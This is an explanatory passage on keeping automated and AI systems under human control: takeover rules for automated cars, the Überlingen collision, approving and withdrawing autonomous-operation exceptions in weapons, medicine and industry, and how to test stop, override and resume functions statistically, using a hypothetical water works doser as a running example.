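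*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers cars and other vehicles that keep their lane and speed on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. It took effect on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The regulation originally limited this automated driving to 60 kilometres an hour and now allows up to 130.

When the system meets a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, asking the driver to take over, and keeps driving while it waits. It must escalate the warning within four seconds, normally with a vibration or similar signal the driver can feel. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which slows the car to a stop with its hazard lights on. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

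In a 2019 analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, well under ten seconds. Slow responses can take longer than ten. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator without time pressure. Half of those with no other task took over within about 4.6 seconds, but the slowest response took almost 26. The drivers might have responded faster in an emergency, although taking control does not show that a driver has understood the traffic.

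Regulation 157 provides for drivers who are slow to respond by requiring the system to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement. If the system cannot confirm this, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand, a request to take over, within 15 seconds. The car can also stop without the driver's help. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 to stop at the gentle braking rate the regulation aims for. The demand therefore has to come more than half a kilometre ahead, unless the car slows down while it waits.

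If a lorry ahead drops its load, ten seconds is too long to wait. When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system to brake or swerve by itself. If the driver tries to switch the system off, it may stay on until the danger has passed. It may also suppress a steering movement that would cause a crash. Otherwise, the driver can override the system at any time.

The regulation specifies performance and leaves the choice of software to the manufacturer. Systems that use camera images usually rely on machine learning to recognise lanes and vehicles.

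### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. Its logic uses fixed time thresholds, not machine learning. Two aircraft's systems coordinate these instructions so that one climbs while the other descends, but the pilots have to carry them out.

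BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute:

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | The air traffic controller tells the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: descend. The crew obeys | TCAS: climb. The crew has begun to descend |
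| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take it in | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued a command to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had to choose between the controller and TCAS in a few seconds, without a clear rule.

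The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because it had no automatic link to the ground. He was working alone at two desks, and technicians had switched off the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried 11 times to call him.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed the first TCAS instructions. The controller's instruction would probably also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, since both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they met.

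BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever air traffic control says, unless doing so is too dangerous. FlightGlobal quoted BFU as calling TCAS a "semi-automatic" last line of defence that allows only one procedure, following its instruction. Airbus later offered an autopilot that follows the instruction automatically.

The same conflict could arise during a chlorine leak. The AI system might issue an instruction to close the valve while a manager telephones the operator to keep the chlorine flowing because a hospital needs water. The works should decide beforehand which instruction the operator must follow, and the manager should be able to see what the AI system has proposed.

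### Safe states and new hazards

Closing the chlorine valve by mistake interrupts the dosing, and someone can reopen it after an inspection. Raising the dose by mistake can poison people. Both actions might be responses to a real emergency, but C is small for closing the valve and enormous for raising the dose.

Suppose an alarm for a surge of pathogens triggered an automatic dose of 5.0 milligrams per litre. If p and f have the same values as for the leak, and the untreated surge and a needless overdose each cause harm of 1,000, the right side of the harm test is 600. The left side cannot exceed 200, even if the operator never answers. A slow response from the operator is therefore not a reason to raise the dose automatically, though it may be a reason to close the outlet automatically.

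The same reasoning applies to power lines. Cutting power to a line that may have fallen on a road is a good candidate for automation. Switching it back on could electrocute a repair worker, so whoever authorizes automatic switching should consider the two commands separately.

A move towards a safe state is also easier to test, because engineers know what state the equipment should end up in. An action that keeps a process running, such as choosing a dose during a storm, is harder to test because the amount must also be right.

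However, a state that is safe for one person can endanger another. A car that stops protects whoever is in front of it but can be hit from behind. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that automatic braking had activated for no apparent reason. Six described collisions with minor injuries. Regulation 157 requires a system that drives faster than 60 kilometres an hour to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that the car need not stop in fast traffic if it can reach a safer place.

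Shutting down an essential service is harder still, because C grows with time. Suppose the works closes its outlet whenever chlorine dosing stops, and a reservoir can supply the town for four hours. A needless closure costs 20 during those four hours and 500 afterwards, when the hospital and fire hydrants lose water. If the operator is late half the time, the left side of the harm test is still 100, but the right side rises from 12 to 300.

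The works can avoid that choice by closing the valve automatically and requiring approval to reopen it, as with the pump after a trip. The operator then has up to four hours to inspect the store room. This works only if somebody can get there and restart the dosing before the reservoir runs out. A works without a reservoir would need a second chlorine supply or have to accept more risk from leaks.

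Engineers can also reduce needless shutdowns. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a refinery steam plant where a needless trip could severely disrupt operations. Simulations showed that a trip with a lower setting and a time delay still protected the plant, while giving the ordinary controls a chance to recover from less severe faults. The works could likewise wait 45 seconds after detecting a small amount of gas and close the valve only if the reading persisted. Detection, delay and closure would take two and a quarter minutes, less than half of the five minutes available. For a high reading, the valve should close immediately.

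## How is autonomous operation approved as an exception?

A person can authorise a class of AI actions in advance instead of approving each one. The water works could let its AI system close the chlorine valve whenever it detects a gas leak. A named manager would sign a document, called an autonomous exception, that defines what the system may do, under which conditions and for how long. The US military and US medical regulators have formal procedures for such permission, while companies that automate their own plants mostly set their own rules.

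An operator who approves one dose can look at the river, the sensors and the proposed amount first. An engineer who approves every overnight dose up to 2.0 milligrams per litre sees none of those doses, so has to judge how often the system will be wrong while the permission lasts, how much harm the worst permitted dose could do, and whether the equipment will detect conditions that the permission does not cover.

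If the doser changes the dose eight times a night, an engineer approves 2,920 doses a year with one signature. An operator who misreads a proposal lets through one bad dose, but an engineer who types 3.0 instead of 2.0 exposes the town every night until somebody notices. However, the engineer can spend weeks running tests and consulting colleagues before deciding, and an operator in a storm cannot.

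### An exception for the chlorine valve

Closing the valve automatically during a leak is a good candidate for an exception, because operators sometimes answer too late and a needless closure does little damage. Suppose the works gets five leak alarms a year, one of them real. The document might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Close the valve on the chlorine tank. Reopening it and changing the dose still need the operator's approval |
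| Operating envelope | At least two gas detectors working, four hours of water in the reservoir, and the software version that the engineers tested |
| Evidence | The system recognised all 300 simulated leaks, and the valve closed within 30 seconds in all 60 tests |
| Accountable signatory | The works manager, by name |
| Monitoring | An engineer reviews every closure within a day and tests the detectors with gas every month |
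| Withdrawal | Immediately after a missed leak, a failed valve test or four needless closures in a quarter |
| Fallback | A simple gas switch closes the valve, a second operator joins each shift, and staff keep people out of the yard |
| Expiry | Twelve months after signature, with no automatic renewal |

The evidence supports a limited claim. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below

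1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 1% for 300 tests. That holds only for leaks like the simulated ones. If the engineers simulated cracked pipes and nothing else, they know little about how the system would handle a slow leak from the valve itself.

The fallback is the gas switch, which works without an operator's approval. Asking the operator before closing the valve would bring back the original danger, because the works wrote the exception when operators proved too slow. The gas switch will cause more false alarms than the AI system. The extra operator deals with those alarms, and the manager has to be able to pay for that shift before signing.

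Withdrawal triggers can also give false alarms. The works expects four needless closures a year even from a healthy system. If these come at random, a rule of "two in a month" would suspend a healthy system in about 42% of years, compared with about 7% for "four in a quarter".

The expiry date matters most when people are busy. A permission that lasts until somebody reviews it can still be in force after the detectors have been replaced and the manager who signed it and the staff who remember why it exists have left. If the permission ends on a set date, the works loses the automatic closure unless someone reviews the evidence again.

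### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times.

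Before fielding, the officials verify the test results, training, legal review and monitoring regime. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The weapon must complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request operator input. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covered.

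Some autonomous weapons do not need senior review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These weapons may select only materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, not people. Ordinary procurement rules still apply, and officials must document why a weapon qualifies.

The exemption follows the same reasoning as the time test, but it does not mean that the risk is low. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were defensive systems of this general kind.

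The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review for urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver and requires no later review, so a weapon could stay in use long after the emergency. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

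The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical account from a privacy organisation, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Anyone relying on the 2023 text will need to check whether a later version has replaced it.

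Congress may make the review harder to drop by writing it into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would do this and also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially useful to officials deciding whether to approve later weapons, because weapons that rarely fail produce few accidents to learn from.

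### Autonomous detection of eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and early treatment prevents much of the vision loss. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a screening result for the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. It recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in 12 months, so a missed case can go untreated for a year.

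Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. The developers froze the software beforehand. Clinic staff took the retinal pictures after four hours of training, much as they would in ordinary use. A separate reading centre judged each patient's condition from more detailed images that professional photographers took.

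Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The system detected 173 of them (87%) and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 people (90%) and referred 65 unnecessarily. About 4% of the people it cleared had more than mild disease.

The detection rate was above the 85% target, but its 95% confidence interval ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true rate could be slightly below the target. The company paid for the trial, and its founder was the lead author.

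The FDA officials who authorised the system knew that it would miss roughly one case in eight, but not which patients those would be. Approving any exception means accepting some errors in advance, which an eye specialist reviewing a single image never has to do. That decision is easier to defend when many patients would otherwise not be examined at all.

The FDA also limited the system's use to adults aged 22 or older and to a specified camera. It excluded pregnant patients, because the disease can progress quickly during pregnancy, and people who already have symptoms such as persistent loss of vision. The company had to identify in advance which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

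The product is still on the market under the name LumineticsCore. The FDA cleared two competitors, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying for autonomous retinal screening in 2021.

### From advice to direct control in industry

Google's data centres first used AI only to make recommendations to operators. In 2016 Google's DeepMind laboratory reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Operators checked and carried out each recommendation themselves, and they told the developers that this took too much effort. In August 2018 Google announced that the AI system now controlled the cooling directly.

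Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards settings with low-confidence predictions and checks the rest against safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen settings against a separate set of limits. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the building then returns to its ordinary rules.

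Google reported average savings of about 30%, up from 12% when direct control began nine months earlier. It had kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result. In 2022 DeepMind researchers reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments with a related system in two commercial buildings.

The chemical plant is closer to the water works because it handles hazardous materials. In January and February 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let a reinforcement learning controller run part of a distillation process at a plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The controller ran for 35 days without a break. Operators had previously adjusted the valves in this process by hand.

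The companies trained the controller on a simulator, and experienced plant staff checked its proposed valve settings before it controlled anything. The plant's existing control system and its interlocks stayed in place. In March 2023, after about a year of further operation, ENEOS Materials adopted the controller for regular use. The companies reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control.

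In late 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several such controllers were running at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They reported early reductions of 10% to 15% in steam and solvent use and about 5% in electricity use.

The companies reported all of these savings themselves and used different baselines. Savings are easier to achieve over manual valve settings than over a well-tuned automatic controller. More importantly for safety, none of the figures measures how often the AI system proposed something dangerous or how often the limits stopped it, so the published safeguards are a better guide for the water works than the savings.

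The four routes differ in who decides, but they share a gap:

| Route | Who approves | What can reopen or end the permission | Published expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Senior defence officials, twice | A substantial change to the weapon or its use | None |
| Retinopathy screening | The FDA | A significant change to the software, or action by the FDA | None |
| Google's cooling | The company | An operator leaving AI control | None |
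| The distillation controller | The plant's owner | Not published | None |

Some other government exceptions do expire. The same White House memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policy, but lets agency heads grant exceptions. Each exception can last at most a year. The agency head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate the task. The 2023 directive sets no comparable deadline for a weapon fielded under an urgent-need waiver.

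### How exceptions widen

An organisation can widen a system's permission to act autonomously without changing its software. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to engage. If so, only policy and operating procedure prevent the drone from being an autonomous weapon, and a commander could change those much faster than an engineer could redesign the drone.

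*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. These passages describe future systems, and the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

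Vague wording can have the same effect. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against one formation, which scatters before they arrive. The operator approved an attack on a group that no longer exists, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks across the area. At the water works, "doses during a storm" would be just as vague unless the document gave a cloudiness reading at which the storm begins and ends.

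The most persuasive reason to widen a permission is a good record. If the doser runs for 1,000 nights without proposing a hazardous dose, the formula above gives 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.3% a night. A manager might then propose lifting the ban on automatic dosing when the river is both muddy and close to freezing. But if the river was in that state on only four of those nights, the record for such conditions is four nights long, and the risk could be as high as 53% a night at the same confidence level.

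Waiting longer would not solve this. To show that the risk of failure on muddy, freezing nights is below 1%, the works would need 299 such nights in a row without a failure. Only four in every 1,000 nights are muddy and freezing, so that would take about 205 years.

The works could learn faster by letting the doser make proposals on such nights while the operator still decides. Each night would then add evidence without putting anyone at risk, and engineers could fill the gaps with simulations. It could extend the permission in stages:

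- clear nights with doses up to 1.2
- clear nights with doses up to 2.0
- muddy nights above 5 degrees
- muddy nights near freezing

Each stage would need tests under the conditions it adds, a new signature and a new expiry date. The last stage might never be worth the effort.

US medical regulation has a version of staged extension. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes together with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what harm they could do. It can then make those changes without a new application, but changes outside the plan go back to the regulator.

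### Withdrawing permission and giving it back

The value of an exception depends on how well the system is monitored. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines call for it. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

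Withdrawal can be gradual. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, proposes reducing an AI system's permissions in steps as doubts about it grow. The system would first lose the power to act but still give advice, and later would only pass on data without interpreting it. A doser that had already gone back to giving advice because its sensors disagreed could lose that role too if the river data proved faulty.

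The same article distinguishes a person's ability to override a system from the organisation's ability to keep operating afterwards. An operator who has not set a dose by hand for two years can still press "manual", but doing so may not make the water any safer. The article therefore recommends that control rooms sometimes run with part of the AI switched off. At the water works, an unannounced hour of manual dosing would show whether the fallback staffing described in the exception exists in practice.

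Restoring a permission requires evidence beyond the repair itself, because the fault may have masked another one. After a technician replaces a faulty sensor, for example, the works could require a week of correct proposals under human approval before restoring the permission. Anyone on shift should be able to suspend the exception, as with the stop button, but only the person who signed it should be able to restore it.

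### The cost of refusing

Restricting autonomous operation can also harm people. In 2024 Wolf and colleagues published a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. Half had an autonomous eye examination during their clinic visit, and the others were referred to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. The trial measured whether patients completed an examination, not whether this saved their sight, and the researchers included the founder of the company that makes the system. Even so, a rule that only a specialist may examine the eye would have left most of the second group unexamined.

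The participants were younger than the FDA's minimum age, so the trial also gathered evidence outside the approved conditions, under the controls of a study. This evidence is a much better basis for widening the permission than a long record with older patients.

The military version of the argument appears in a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The department issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

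Requiring reasons for a refusal is fair, because an official who blocks a useful defence may otherwise never have to answer for failing to protect the people it would have helped. But if officials don't have to explain approvals just as carefully, they will learn that approving is less work than refusing.

The memorandum also directs approvers to grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, while the paperwork continues. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time where the conditions are the same. But a weapon that proved safe in a desert may behave differently beside an airport, and somebody has to decide whether the two settings count as the same use.

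The works can use the figures from the harm test to calculate the expected loss from delay. With operators late for one alarm in five, the expected loss per alarm is 44 when waiting for approval and 16 with automatic closure. At five alarms a year, another year of testing therefore adds an expected loss of 140. The extra year is worthwhile only if testing has a good enough chance of finding a fault that would cause a larger loss.

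A short exception with close monitoring is probably better for the valve than another year of tests. By the same reasoning, waiting would be better for storm doses, where a wrong action could poison the town.

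## How is controllability tested?

Engineers test controllability by having people override, stop and restart a working system and refuse its proposed actions, then recording whether each intervention succeeds and how long it takes. Some trials must include faults, such as a broken network link or a failed sensor, because people are most likely to need to intervene then. The operators need to be tested too, because they may notice a problem, such as a drug overdose, too late for a working stop button to prevent harm.

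### Verification and validation in ISO/IEC TS 8200

Clause 9 of ISO/IEC TS 8200 separates verification from validation. In engineering generally, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what people need it to do. The free preview includes only the headings of the clause. With their usual engineering meanings, they would lead to questions like these at the water works:

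| Heading in clause 9 | Question at the water works |
|---|---|
| Functional testing | Does the doser stop when someone presses stop? |
| Non-functional testing | How fast does it stop, and does it still stop with eight proposals waiting? |
| Validation | Can the operators on duty keep an overdose from reaching homes? |
| Retrospective validation | Do last year's records show that they did? |

The clause is at most four pages long, so it probably contains no detailed procedures or pass marks for particular industries. Annexes A and B each contain about two pages of example records, one for verification and one for validation. Both annexes are informative, so a company can comply without following them.

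The preview of ISO/IEC TS 8200 includes clause 6.1, which gives testers criteria for effective control. The controller must act when the system can respond with acceptable side effects, use the right control points, and get the intended result. An operator who presses "manual" during the breakfast peak may stop the doser and still fail to meet these criteria, because under-dosing follows.

The specification also notes that a system can operate as specified while in an unsafe state. Suppose the doser's requirements let it finish a 15-minute dosing cycle before it obeys a stop command. A doser that stops 14 minutes after the command passes verification, but it fails validation if the overdose reaches the first house in four minutes.

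No test plan can cover everything the doser might do. TS 8200 notes that nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. The authorisation gate is much easier to check because it has only ten states and a fixed list of transitions. Software can search every path and confirm that none reaches "executing" without passing through "approved". ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, still a draft in April 2026, covers such formal methods alongside simulation and evaluation. The proof applies only to the design, so a wiring mistake could still connect the doser directly to the pump.

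Retrospective validation usually means judging a system already in use from its accumulated records. It is cheap, and it may be the only option for a doser that the works installed years ago without a test plan. But the log doesn't record failures to intervene, so it might show 40 successful stops and omit the three occasions when an operator should have pressed the button and did not. To find those, an engineer also has to check the chlorine readings.

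TS 8200 places little emphasis on the duty to test. In the original proposal, which the AI Standards Hub reproduces, the committee wrote that the effectiveness of control transfer "needs to be tested", but the published introduction has the weaker wording "can be tested".

### A test plan for the doser

The works could test four interventions under four conditions, which makes 16 combinations. The engineers should write down the required result of each one before they start:

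| | Normal load | Lost communications | Faulty sensor | Shift change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The old dose continues | The proposal expires and the planned fallback begins | The refusal holds when the reading returns to normal | The refusal holds after the next operator logs in |
| Override | The pump takes the operator's dose | The operator sets the dose through the separate connection | The doser does not undo the operator's dose | Exactly one operator holds the controls |
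| Stop | No queued command runs | The executor rejects commands once the "carry on" signal disappears | The stop works while alarms are sounding | Anyone from either shift can stop the doser |
| Resume | The doser starts with an empty queue | The doser stays off until the link works | The doser stays off until someone repairs the sensor | Only the shift manager now on duty can restart it |

To test lost communications, the engineers should cut the link at three points in separate runs: before the approval, between the approval and the command, and just after the command but before the pump's controller replies. In the last case, the executor has no confirmation that the pump has changed speed, and it has to check before it does anything else. The engineers should also test a link that fails in one direction, so that commands still get through but readings do not come back.

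A sensor stuck at a believable 0.9 milligrams per litre is harder to notice, and probably more dangerous, than a dead sensor, which is an easy test because it sets off an obvious alarm.

If each of the three daily shift changes takes ten minutes, they occupy about 2% of the day. Of 300 trials at random times, only about six would fall in a shift change, so the engineers have to schedule trials for those periods deliberately. They can run the whole plan safely by diverting the pump's output into a waste tank and feeding the doser recorded river data.

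Each trial produces four measurements, one of which is whether the intervention succeeded by a definition the engineers fixed beforehand. Even if the button worked, the trial is a failure if the pump stopped only after the overdose had left the works.

Another measure is the time to effect. The clock should start when the hazardous condition appears, because starting it at the button press measures only the equipment's delay. Recording both times shows how much of the delay comes from people. The engineers also have to decide what counts as the effect, because the pump may slow within seconds while the chlorine level in the tank takes minutes to fall.

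To test whether a stop is complete, the engineers can plant a harmless marked command in each place where a command might wait: the operator's queue, the executor, the pump controller's timetable and a helper program that the doser has started. They then press stop and watch until the latest scheduled time has passed. The stop counts as complete only if none of the commands runs. Scoring three out of four as "75% complete" would hide that the pump changed speed after somebody had stopped the AI system.

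The last measurement is the state of the system after handback, when the doser takes control again. The engineers should compare the dose, the limits, the queue and the list of approvers with their expected values, and look for errors that built up while the doser was off. Many controllers add a correction that grows for as long as a reading stays below target. Suppose the correction grows by 0.02 milligrams per litre a minute, and an operator holds the dose at 1.0 for an hour with the outlet reading slightly below target. If the correction kept growing during that hour, it has reached 1.2, and the controller's first command on resuming will be for 2.2. Control engineers call this integral windup and prevent it by making the controller start from the current dose.

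### What 300 trials prove

As with the simulated gas leaks, 300 independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass them all only about 5% of the time. The true rate could still be 0.9%, or zero. The earlier risk calculation assumed that the trip fails 1 time in 100, which these trials would just about support. The works would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 1,000.

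Each failure makes the test longer. The works needs 473 trials to claim a failure rate below 1% if one trial fails, and 628 if two fail. If the engineers repair a fault after trial 200, they have to restart the count, because the first 200 trials tested different software.

Times need as many trials as failure rates do. Suppose an overdose reaches the first house in 240 seconds, and 300 trials of the stop under normal load give these results:

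| Measure | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Median | 35 |
| 95th percentile | 95 |
| 99th percentile | 210 |
| Slowest | 250 |

The 99th percentile, the time that only 1 trial in 100 exceeds, appears to be within the limit. But it depends on the three or four slowest trials, so another 300 trials could give a quite different figure. A cautious engineer can use the slowest trial instead. With 95% confidence, the slowest of 299 trials is at least as slow as the true 99th percentile. (For the 95th percentile, 59 trials are enough.) Here the slowest took 250 seconds, so the works cannot yet claim that 99% of stops happen in time. Counting that trial as a failure leads to the same conclusion, because with one failure in 300 the true failure rate could be as high as 1.6%.

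All of this applies only to the scenario the engineers tested. Suppose they press stop 300 times with the same two commands in the queue. If the software does the same thing every time, trials 2 to 300 add almost nothing, and none of them shows what happens with a broken link. Spreading the 300 trials across all 16 combinations gives about 19 each, and 19 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate for that combination is below about 15%. Showing that the rate is below 1% for each of the 16 would take nearly 4,800 trials in total.

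People press stop when something has gone wrong, so real interventions are unlikely to be spread evenly across the 16 combinations, and a pooled result of 300 trials without a failure could mislead. If half of all real stops happened during a sensor fault, the 19 trials of that combination would matter far more than the rest. The works should therefore run most of its trials on the combinations where it expects most interventions. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* similarly bases the choice and priority of tests on the AI system's risks.

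Lost communications, a faulty sensor and a shift change can also coincide, and allowing for every mixture of them would double the number of combinations to 32. Software can run thousands of trials overnight against a simulated plant, but trials with operators are much slower.

If ten operators do 30 trials each, the 300 results are not independent, because an operator who misreads the screen once will probably misread it again. A common correction divides the number of trials by

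1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 trials are worth about 77, and even a perfect record shows only that the failure rate is below about 4%. If each operator always did the same thing, the 300 trials would be worth ten and the bound would be 26%. More operators with fewer trials each would provide better evidence for the same effort.

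### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a safety assessment can go wrong when it relies on a human response that nobody has tested realistically. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which used fixed rules rather than AI and pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. False readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

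In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, pull back on the controls and correct the trim, the setting that holds the nose at a given angle. It also assumed that if the problem persisted, they would follow a memorised procedure to cut power to the trim motor.

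Boeing tested this in a simulator, but simulated only the movement and not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the same failure also set off a vibrating stall warning and alerts about inconsistent airspeed and altitude, none of which the simulator tests had included. The NTSB also looked at the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which the crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. The three crews responded in different ways, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

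According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Such a slow response from an expert should have cast doubt on the assumption for other pilots.

The NTSB recommended that the US aviation regulator make manufacturers consider how all the alerts from a failure, taken together, affect pilots. It also asked for better ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond.

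The engineers at the water works could repeat Boeing's mistake by only typing a false dose of 5.0 into the approval screen and checking whether the operator refuses it. A real fault in the flow meter might also set off a low-flow alarm, a pump warning and a call from the next treatment works. To test the operator properly, the engineers have to make the meter itself fail and let every alarm sound. They should test the people who work the night shift, not the engineers who designed the screen.

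Even a realistic trial makes errors more common than in real life, which probably makes operators more alert. Only 1 real proposal in 1,000 is hazardous, so testing operators on 300 hazardous proposals at that rate would take 300,000 proposals, or 41 years. One fake proposal a week, as suggested earlier, is a workable compromise and gives 52 tests a year. If the operators missed ten of the 52, the estimated miss rate would be 19%, but the true rate could be roughly 10% to 32%, so after a year the works still could not rule out the 30% miss rate assumed in the risk calculation.

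### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* is a 2025 position paper by two psychology and AI researchers and a member of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. It compares checklists with empirical tests as ways of checking the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. An assessor using a checklist might check whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows that people tend to trust AI outputs too much, and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while assessors measured whether they detected errors, intervened when necessary and overrode bad outputs correctly.

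Checklists are cheap and easy to audit, but an organisation can tick every box and still have ineffective oversight. The 737 MAX had a memorised procedure and a switch that cut off the trim motor, and a checklist would have recorded both. Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they need specialists in human behaviour, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. The paper warns that experiments may take too many resources and suggests adding one where a checklist does not give a clear answer.

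The workload seems manageable for the water works. Three hundred operator trials of ten minutes each take 50 hours, plus preparation. The overseer's decisions are also easier to judge there than in a test of hiring software, because an engineer can say whether a dose was dangerous, whereas people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair.

The paper also argues that without concrete standards, a company audited after the event can justify almost any arrangement as the best possible one. This is much harder if a plant fixes its pass marks before the trials, for instance that 99% of stops take effect within 240 seconds.

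Standards bodies are trying to fill the gap. When the paper appeared, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were developing a Trustworthiness Framework, and ISO/IEC had a committee draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. A committee draft comes before the ballots that settle the final text, so its content can still change considerably. The European work has more legal weight. If the European Commission formally accepts a standard under the AI Act, systems that meet the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An ISO/IEC document does not have this effect in the EU by itself. A buyer who wants tested oversight before these standards are final should put the trials and pass marks in the contract.

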